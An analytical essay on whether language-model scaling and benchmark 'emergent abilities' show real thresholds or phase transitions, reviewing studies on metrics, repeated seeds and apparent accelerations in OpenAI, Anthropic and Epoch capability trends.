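This is a power-law curve with an exponent of 1. For a six-sided die, the extra loss is 0.0025 after 1,000 rolls and 0.00025 after 10,000, even though the rolls are independent and nothing is near a transition.

Exponents below 1 can come from the data. If a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and the usefulness of the $k$th skill is proportional to $k^{-1.3}$, the loss that remains after $n$ skills is proportional to

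$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-1.3} \approx \frac{n^{-0.3}}{0.3}$$

Learning ten times as many skills then halves the remaining loss. The total loss would look smooth even if each skill appeared abruptly. Other theories derive power laws from the spectrum of the data in linear models, or from the geometry of data that lie close to a smooth surface.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the training data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict random walks on a random graph. The graph had about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and at each step the walk moved to a neighbour chosen at random. Neither the number of links per point nor the transition probabilities followed a power law, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially. The loss still fell roughly as a power law, with average exponents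 of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

Random graphs have a critical point at an average of one link per point, where a connected cluster first spans much of the graph. This graph had about 13 links per point, so it was far from that transition. The experiment is good evidence that a scaling law requires neither power laws in the data nor data from a system near a critical point, but it doesn't identify what causes the scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open the possibility that power laws develop in the network's internal activity, and their results on random graphs depended on careful tuning of the training settings.

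The exponents also changed with the data. For model size, the average exponent was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer and about 0.50 on ordinary text. Different training settings lowered the exponent for ordinary text to 0.35. Critical exponents usually stay the same when the details of a system change, so these look more like properties of a particular task and training setup. But exponents vary in some critical systems, so this argument is only suggestive.

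### What would count against a power law or a break

The most direct evidence against a power-law curve would be residuals with a clear pattern that is larger than the spread between repeated runs. By that standard, the Chinchilla law's assumption that size and data act separately is probably false, although the law is still accurate enough for many purposes near the middle of the grid. A power-law curve also fails if its exponent keeps drifting as the fitting range moves, even with the floor free to vary, or if another curve with no more parameters consistently predicts larger runs better. A large run that falls outside a range published in advance is even stronger evidence, provided the range included the noise between runs.

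Researchers should compare a claimed break with a single power law with its own floor. The claim fails if that simpler curve predicts the later runs equally well, or if the break moves substantially when a few models are left out. The claim is also doubtful if the training recipe changed at the same scale. For example, a learning rate that suits small models but not large ones can bend the curve by itself. Researchers could check this by retraining models on both sides of the break with several random seeds and separately tuned settings.

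Even a break that passes these checks may not be a phase transition. Finite-size scaling compares systems of different sizes while varying another quantity, but an ordinary scaling plot already has size or compute on its horizontal axis. A researcher could instead plot loss against the amount of data for networks of several widths and estimate $f$ for each. If the break is a phase transition that sharpens with width, $f$ should keep shrinking towards zero as width increases. If $f$ levels off, the break is a crossover.

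## When does a jump in benchmark score with scale count as a threshold?

A model's score on a benchmark can jump while its loss falls smoothly, because the score depends on how answers are graded. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 99%, its score rises from 11% to 90%. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many reported jumps arise this way, and whether any of the others are thresholds.

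### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted published scores for several families of language models against training compute, with one point per trained model. In the cases they selected, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. They called this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

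| Test | Model family | Parameters at which scores left chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| The same | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| The same | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
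| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues expected better data or training to shift these scales. They had also noticed the problem with metrics. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that this does not explain why scores begin to rise sharply at a particular scale, or let anyone predict that scale.

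The Word in Context benchmark shows why the claim mattered. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. PaLM later scored above chance because it was larger, without the redesign they had proposed.

### Errors that multiply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most jumps come from the metric. If a model gets each of $L$ tokens right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^L$. For an answer with ten steps:

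| Accuracy on each step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with all ten right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. But performance improved gradually when the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct.

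"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice metric that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. This suggests that the metrics may produce the jumps, but the figure needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics. If nine in ten results used them, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them even if the metrics had no effect.

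A metric that gives partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that 2724 is only one edit away from the correct sum, 9724, although it is wrong by 7,000. They also list several tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit, including translation from French to English. Partial credit doesn't always stop errors from multiplying. BLEU, a standard translation score, takes a geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one to four words. If each word is right with probability $p$, that mean is roughly $p^{2.5}$.

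Multiplying errors delays the rise in a score, but it doesn't necessarily make the rise steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that loss per token falls as a power of model size $N$. The probability of getting all $L$ tokens right is then

$$\exp\left[-L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right]$$

where $c$ and $a$ are constants. A longer answer moves this curve to models that are $L^{1/a}$ times larger, but its shape on a logarithmic axis stays the same. The score climbs from 10% to 90% while $N$ grows by a factor of about $22^{1/a}$, however long the answer is. With $a = 0.34$, the exponent for model size in the Chinchilla law, that factor is about 9,000, and nobody would call the result a jump. So a jump also requires the loss on that particular task to fall unusually fast.

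This seems to be what happened with addition. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit sums for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The negative logarithms of these accuracies are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. As model size grows, they fall with an exponent of 0.78 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two, which is close to a single power law. Extrapolating from the two smaller models predicts 72% for the largest. Rounding in the two smaller models' scores alone could put the prediction anywhere from 60% to 83%, so the measured 80% fits a smooth curve.

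That is only one prediction, made in hindsight, but it means a rise from 8% to 80% does not require a threshold. It does not explain why loss on arithmetic fell so much faster than loss on ordinary text.

### When a score of zero isn't zero

A score that stays at zero as models grow may only mean that the test has too few questions. If a model gets none of 200 questions right, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing all 200. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 66% of the time would have that success rate, so it can appear to lack the ability completely. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance.

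Small tests also inflate the emergence score, a measure of suddenness that divides the total rise by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models have true scores of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.5% and 90%, the emergence score is 82. On a test with 50 questions, the first three could easily score zero, which would make the median step zero and the emergence score infinite. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's group counted a case as emergent only above 100, so this case would count as emergent with the measured scores but not with the true ones.

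Measuring a success rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 questions. Where questions can be generated automatically, as in arithmetic, testing a model on that many takes much less compute than training another model, and the results would allow forecasts like the one for addition.

A jump can matter in practice even when the underlying score rises smoothly. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly gains far more when accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99% than when it rises from 60% to 80%. A user who can tolerate failures and retry crosses a practical threshold earlier. At 80% accuracy per step, a single attempt at all ten steps succeeds about 11% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 68% of the time. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the change of metric fully dispelled the notion of emergence. It clearly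 doesn't for users, though the smoother metric is still the better guide for forecasting.

### A tipping point in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

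MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is under 0.4 percentage points. A shortage of questions therefore cannot explain the flat stretch in its scores.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same tipping point. The second metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It was already falling before the tipping point, which seems to support Schaeffer's group, but the models did not beat 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%, until the loss reached about 2.2.

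Schaeffer's group used the Brier score, where lower is better, to argue that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappear. That argument is incomplete unless the smaller models also beat a guess that gives every option equal probability. A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that confidently picks one option at random averages 1.5, and it can halve that score by spreading its probability evenly across the options.

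The tipping point is good evidence that changing the metric does not remove every late start. It is weaker evidence of a threshold, because Du and colleagues did not compare it with a smooth alternative. If a model's margin over chance doubles each time its loss falls by 0.05, and reaches 20 points at a loss of 1.95, the margin is 0.6 points at a loss of 2.2 and less than 0.2 at 2.3. On a plot, this smooth curve would appear to have a tipping point near 2.2.

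The value 2.2 also applies only to these models. Loss depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so 2.2 can't be compared with the log-perplexities that Pachocki linked to abilities in OpenAI's models. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same perplexity but performed very differently on later tasks.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Nearly all of these plots have one training run per model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds. In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 networks at each of 14 combinations of width and depth.

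At many network sizes, the scores formed two clusters because some networks had learned to add longer numbers and others almost completely failed, although only the random seed differed. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs (those scoring above 20%) mostly rose gradually.

A gradual shift of this kind can easily look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%, but a researcher with one run per size sees only scores of 0% or 90%. There is a 57% chance that those scores jump once from 0% to 90% and stay there, and a 41% chance that they fall at least once as the models grow.

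One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. Successful networks first appeared at a depth of three layers or a width of two attention heads (the units that let a transformer relate one token to another). Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only when the networks were well above it, so a single series of runs would usually put the threshold too high.

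The clusters remained when a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, replaced accuracy. This metric is still sensitive to a single bad token. The next experiment used ordinary loss, so it gives better evidence.

Zhao and colleagues took two existing language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the smaller model's runs scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and above 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The larger model had no cluster of failed runs at 10%.

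For the 10% mixture, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample is from the closest single-peaked distribution. The test rejected a single peak in the loss with $p < 0.001$. Loss on the training data had only one peak, so the split was specific to the exam questions.

However, the upper cluster began at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, not in whether it knew the answers. Learning the format may also explain part of the tipping point that Du and colleagues found on multiple-choice exams, though not the one they found on mathematics problems, which have no answer options.

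### The nearest thing to a list of avalanche sizes

A list of final scores from many seeds is the closest equivalent to a list of avalanche sizes. Experimenters don't choose the scores, and each run is an independent draw under fixed conditions, which is often not true of successive avalanches. Tests designed for distributions therefore apply, but there is no reason to look for a power law. The relevant prediction is that the scores form two groups, because two kinds of outcome coexist at a first-order transition.

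Two clusters of scores are not enough to establish such a transition, because a network may have two competing solutions at any size. In another of Zhao's experiments, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Most runs with three layers scored around 70%, while most runs with six layers scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so the larger networks followed a rule more consistently but not always the correct one. It would be stronger evidence of a transition if the range of conditions that produces both clusters narrowed as networks grew.

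The main obstacle is the compute required. Each addition run took up to six hours on one graphics processor, so all 2,800 runs needed at most about 17,000 processor-hours. If one run in ten succeeds at some size, a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Training the largest GPT-3 model 29 times would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the compute for PaLM. Resetting the last layers takes much less compute, but all 80 models share the same earlier training, so the experiment can't measure how much full training runs would vary.

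*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) also supports the idea of a minimum capacity. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, and presents the task as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer's group. The task does refute the view that every jump comes from the metric. But the required number of layers depends on the difficulty, and the example doesn't show that any published benchmark jump comes from reaching that number.

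Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. This transition appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric.

### Korean questions with one difficult step

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, tested 20 models on 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs, which took up to seven steps. Another model, GPT-4o, judged where each answer first went wrong. Scores were near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply for larger ones. Straight lines fitted to the weaker models' results predicted those of the five strongest models well at every step except the last. Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulating over the steps cause the jump.

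A straight line is a poor test of that idea. Most of the weaker models scored zero at the last step, and a line through a row of zeros will miss any later rise, whether smooth or sudden. It is more informative to take only the questions on which a model got every earlier step right, and ask how often it got the last one right too. The published scores for each step give these figures:

| Model | Dates: last step right | Zodiac signs: last step right |
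|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2 of 15 | 6 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 2 of 15 | 10 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3 of 12 | 9 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| o1-mini | 0 of 16 | 22 of 22 |
| o1 | 17 of 30 | 28 of 28 |

For zodiac signs, the last step is a simple division. The four Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text, and their success rate at this step rises gradually with size. The smallest model succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, so there is no good evidence of a jump.

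Accumulated errors cannot explain the results for dates. The smallest Qwen model in the table got each of the three steps before the last right in at least 55% of the attempts that reached that step. It then failed the last step 11 times out of 11, which would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening at the same success rate. The last step often requires converting a date to the lunar calendar, and most models couldn't do it. Success doesn't follow size either, since o1-mini failed every time and Llama, with 405 billion parameters, did much worse than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The ability seems to depend on how a developer trained the model rather than on a threshold of scale.

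The stated threshold of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations is also doubtful. Son and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that formula, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model took $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, yet they place it just after the jump.

### What would count as a larger system?

Like plots of loss, plots of benchmark scores already have model size on the horizontal axis, which leaves no separate system size to increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* avoids this problem by keeping the scale $s$ separate from the control parameter $\lambda$. Near a transition at $\lambda_c$, a score should then follow

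$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\left((\lambda-\lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\right)$$

where $F$ is the same curve for every scale. A model with a larger $s$ goes through the change over a narrower range of $\lambda$.

The data from Du and colleagues come close to this design if we treat loss as the control parameter and the number of parameters as the system size. The largest of the three models had 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the points from all three fell on the same curve. A phase transition should have made the largest model's curve steeper, so the shared curve is evidence against one, although nobody measured the steepness or its uncertainty. The experimenter also can't set loss directly, because it is an outcome of training.

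The share of relevant training data is a better control parameter. Zhao and colleagues varied it in Qwen models, but they used only two model sizes, which is too few to distinguish a transition from a crossover. With five or six sizes, researchers could measure the range of mixtures that produces both clusters, or look for crossing curves as Bi and colleagues did for grokking.

Another option is to use task length as the size and parameter count as the control parameter. If errors multiply, longer tasks should need larger models, but scores should rise no more steeply on a logarithmic axis, as in a crossover. If the rise became steeper with every increase in length, multiplication alone would not explain it.

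The number of parameters is also a poor summary of scale. MMLU scores rose above chance at 70 billion parameters in the Chinchilla family and at 280 billion in the Gopher family, although the two models used about the same compute. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, using one set of 1,186 models and another of 4,569. But a curve that combines model families would be smooth even if each family jumped at a different size. Their result is therefore good evidence against a universal threshold, but weak evidence against jumps within a family.

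### Which jumps survive?

Neither the jump in GPT-3's addition scores nor the jump on the Korean zodiac questions counts as evidence of a threshold. The best remaining cases are minimum capacities in small networks, where researchers can repeat the training and change the metric.

Several of the best-known cases can't be tested. On TruthfulQA and Word in Context, only the largest model in a family scored well above chance, so the evidence for a jump is a single point. Many curves fit a row of low scores followed by one high score. Scores from larger models in the same family would rule out some of those curves, and repeated runs of the largest model would show whether its score was typical.

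| Reported jump | Other metrics or cut-offs | Smooth rival curve | Repeated seeds | Sharper in larger systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on addition | Gradual on similar sums | Fits | Not run | Not tested | Rejected |
| LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks | Gradual, but the Brier score can improve without ability | Not tested | Not run | Not tested | Undecided |
| TruthfulQA (Gopher) and Word in Context (PaLM) | Cannot add missing model sizes | Cannot be ruled out | Too costly | Not tested | Untestable with these data |
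| Exam scores at a loss of 2.2 (Du and colleagues) | Survives | Not ruled out | Not run | No sign of it over a 21-fold range | Late start survives; threshold undecided |
| First successes on long addition (Zhao and colleagues) | Survives | The share of successes rises smoothly only above a minimum size | Survives 200 seeds per size | Not tested | Survives as a minimum capacity |
| Korean dates (Son and colleagues) | Last step remains hard when scored separately | Straight line only | Not run | Not tested | Real gap between models, but not a threshold of scale |
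| Korean zodiac signs (Son and colleagues) | Last step improves gradually | Straight line only | Not run | Not tested | Rejected |

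## Has AI progress changed pace abruptly?

OpenAI's published losses have fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, and a leading index of AI capabilities has risen about twice as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Both figures come from plots against release date. Statistical tests can show that such a series does not follow one straight line, but showing that the pace changed suddenly is much harder.

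### Searching for a break

The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960, starts by fitting one straight line to the whole series and adding up the squared errors, $R_1$. It then splits the series at some date, fits a separate line to each side and adds up the squared errors again, $R_2$. With $n$ data points, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_1-R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}$$

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more adjustable numbers. A large $F$ means the fit improves by more than those extra numbers would usually produce by chance.

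The usual cut-offs for $F$ assume that the analyst picked the date in advance. Analysts often try every possible date and keep the one with the largest $F$. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

A bootstrap can correct for this search. The analyst fits a single line, adds random noise to it to make thousands of artificial series, and searches each one for its own best break date. The $p$-value is the share of artificial series whose largest $F$ is at least as large as the real series'. Repeating the search in every series is the same precaution as refitting $x_{\min}$ in every artificial sample when testing a power-law distribution. The noise should also be correlated between successive AI models, because they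 share data and code, so if one is above the line the next probably is too. A bootstrap with independent noise will find too many breaks.

### Why a smooth curve looks like a break

Even with a perfect correction for the search, the test only assesses whether the trend is straight. For example, the parabola $y = t^2$ steepens at a constant rate, with no abrupt change. If separate lines are fitted to the two halves of 20 evenly spaced, noise-free points between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, their total squared error is about one-seventeenth that of a single line. This gives $F \approx 125$, far above the usual cut-off of 3.6. The second line is about three times as steep as the first, so an analyst could wrongly report a highly significant, abrupt threefold acceleration at the midpoint.

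Noise lowers $F$, but more data raises it, so a long enough record of any curved trend will show a statistically significant break, even if the trend is smooth. To test for suddenness, the artificial series should come from the best-fitting smooth curve instead of a straight line. A model with a break should also predict later data better than smooth curves do.

### OpenAI's thirteen losses

Cotra and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at the break, using four adjustable numbers: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. At least seven of the 13 models came out before February 2026, so the later slope depends on at most six models.

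The losses for some of the earlier models are below. The first two come from Pachocki's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's reply.

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
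| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The speed-up is probably too large to be noise. At the later slope, loss would have fallen by about 0.12 between February and mid-November 2026. By comparison, GPT-4.5 differs from its neighbours by only 0.027, and that is enough for it to stand out clearly.

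The sevenfold ratio is less certain. A line through the six models in the table falls by just under 0.03 a year, but without GPT-3.5 it falls by 0.009, which would make the later acceleration look much larger. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit.

The earlier losses also don't follow a straight line. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released four months to a year apart, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 counts. That rate is between half and nearly twice the rate since February 2026. OpenAI's record therefore looks more like two fast falls separated by a long pause than a slow trend that suddenly sped up.

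The pause may partly reflect how the company released models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, so they may share a base model or use very similar ones. If so, the series contains fewer than 13 independent measurements of progress in pretraining, and several release dates are weak evidence of when that progress occurred.

The date of the break also depends on what the analyst plots. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored about the same as GPT-4.5 (February 2025). A plot of OpenAI's best loss so far would therefore stay nearly flat until at least April 2026 and put the break later than METR does.

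### Could the measurement have changed?

All the losses are measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which removes one source of variation between models. But Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the losses may not be adjusted for a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produced 4% fewer tokens from the same code, a model with the same predictive ability would have a loss per token about 4% higher, or 0.036. That would hide more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. The change could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but could not by itself cause a fall in loss in 2026.

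A change in training data might explain the apparent acceleration. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka suggests that some future gains may come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to train on. More code in training would lower the loss on OpenAI's test set even if the model became no better at predicting other text. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Measuring the loss on several fixed sets of text, including some from outside the company, would show whether the acceleration is general.

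Raschka would also like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply started using more compute for pretraining. If they lie below it, the company learned to train better models with the same compute. The plot against release date can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Delayed research or a lasting change of pace?

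The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. gw considers this the null hypothesis against which any more dramatic explanation should be tested.

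The average rate of decline makes this plausible. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by the autumn of 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is about twice the earlier slope in METR's fit, but about a quarter of the later one. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline. Another year at 0.04 would bring it to 0.72, while a year at METR's later slope would bring it to about 0.60. Two or three new models should be enough to tell these predictions apart.

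Anthropic's loss series, which Kaplan published in December 2026, provides a useful comparison. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling. The catch-up explanation predicts this difference, since a company that never stalled should show a smaller break, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster at all.

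Each company measures loss on its own code, so the values are not comparable between companies. According to oaoage's summary, only the slopes are comparable, but slopes also depend on the text, because a model has less room to improve on highly predictable code. It is safer to compare each company's later slope with its own earlier one.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If base models began improving several times faster in February 2026, finished models' scores on capability measures should arguably have risen faster too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar METR index, the MCI. Neither index has a matching break, according to Techkoll's summary of a METR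 note dated 5 December 2026.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. Scores rose by 13.1 points a year across the nine record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to December 2025, and by 18.6 points a year across the next four, from February to June 2026. The difference is 5.5 points a year, with a standard error of about 4.5 if the models' deviations from the trend are independent. These data can't rule out a modest acceleration in February, but they are hard to reconcile with a sevenfold one.

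The METR note offers a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem before answering. The indices allow long outputs, so a model can score higher without getting better at predicting text. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between these two abilities.

OpenAI's earlier models fit this well. AECI rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, but the loss fell by only 0.002. The note is much less convincing about 2026. For the index to stay on a straight line while base models improved faster, gains from longer outputs would have had to slow down at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from work on longer outputs to base models, but this would need evidence.

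A given fall in loss may also raise the index by less than it once did. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. If the lower loss accounted for all 10 points, a further fall of 0.12 should add about 43 points at the same rate. Epoch's index rose by only about 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, and some of that must have come from other improvements.

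The index may still show a break. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, gave a 90% prediction range of about 164 to 174 for a record-setting model in early November. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, at the top of that range. One model at the edge is weak evidence of a new pace, especially because Epoch re-estimates its scale as it adds results. Several models above the range would be much stronger evidence.

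### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 study handles the smooth-curve problem better than most. It compared eight descriptions of progress on each of its four metrics. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with a possible break at a date that software chose, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves, including a parabola, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

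Epoch fitted each description to early data and measured how well it predicted later models, then repeated this with one more observation added each time. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. On the three metrics that showed an acceleration, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several smooth curves also predicted well on each metric. Epoch therefore said it could not determine a precise growth rate.

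On the fourth metric, based on the coding test WeirdML, a single line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis had little power to detect a break.

Epoch's later update, with data to August 2026, gives slopes of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4, released in March 2023. No model beat GPT-4's score until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so GPT-4 is alone at the far left of the plot. Without it, the slope for the other nine non-reasoning models is almost 11 points a year, and the slope for reasoning models is about a third higher instead of roughly double.

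GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. There is no good reason to exclude the model, because the pause after its release was real. But a trend that begins with GPT-4 includes that pause and leaves out the jump before it, which gave GPT-4 a 13-point lead over the version of GPT-3.5 released in June 2023.

The overall frontier, which includes both kinds of model, has 18 successive records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Several simple descriptions fit it as follows:

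| Description | Adjustable numbers, including any break date | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 167 |
| Parabola | 3 | 90 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 31 |
| Two lines with a jump between June and September 2024 | 5 | 19 |

The estimated date of the break depends on whether the fit allows a jump. Two lines that meet fit best with a break no later than February 2024, at least six months before the first reasoning models appeared. With a jump allowed, the best fit puts the break exactly when those models appeared.

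The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence for a change of slope. Epoch's two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, or about four months of progress at the later pace, whether or not the slope is allowed to change. The record rose from 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) to 136.6 (o1-mini, September) and then 142.7 (o1, December). With only one record between the first and last of these models, the data can't distinguish a jump on a single day from a smooth rise over several months.

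### Different companies, different dates

An industry frontier can also combine the differing trends of several companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's thread that continued into 2026, attributes the 2024 acceleration mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but the slope of their trend roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, with Anthropic adopting it later.

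METR reached a similar figure from different data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI and thought AI assistance probably drove much of the gain, though it lacked decisive evidence. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly test the proposed cause.

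Epoch's public scores can be used to test the change of slope, which initially depended on one model in that data. Anthropic's record scores rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next five records, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, rose by 18 points a year, or 14 without Fable 5. This supports dprkay's suspicion that the arrival of larger models caused a jump. dprkay also thinks that two pairs of points in METR's chart are each different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, the points in each pair are not independent evidence of a trend.

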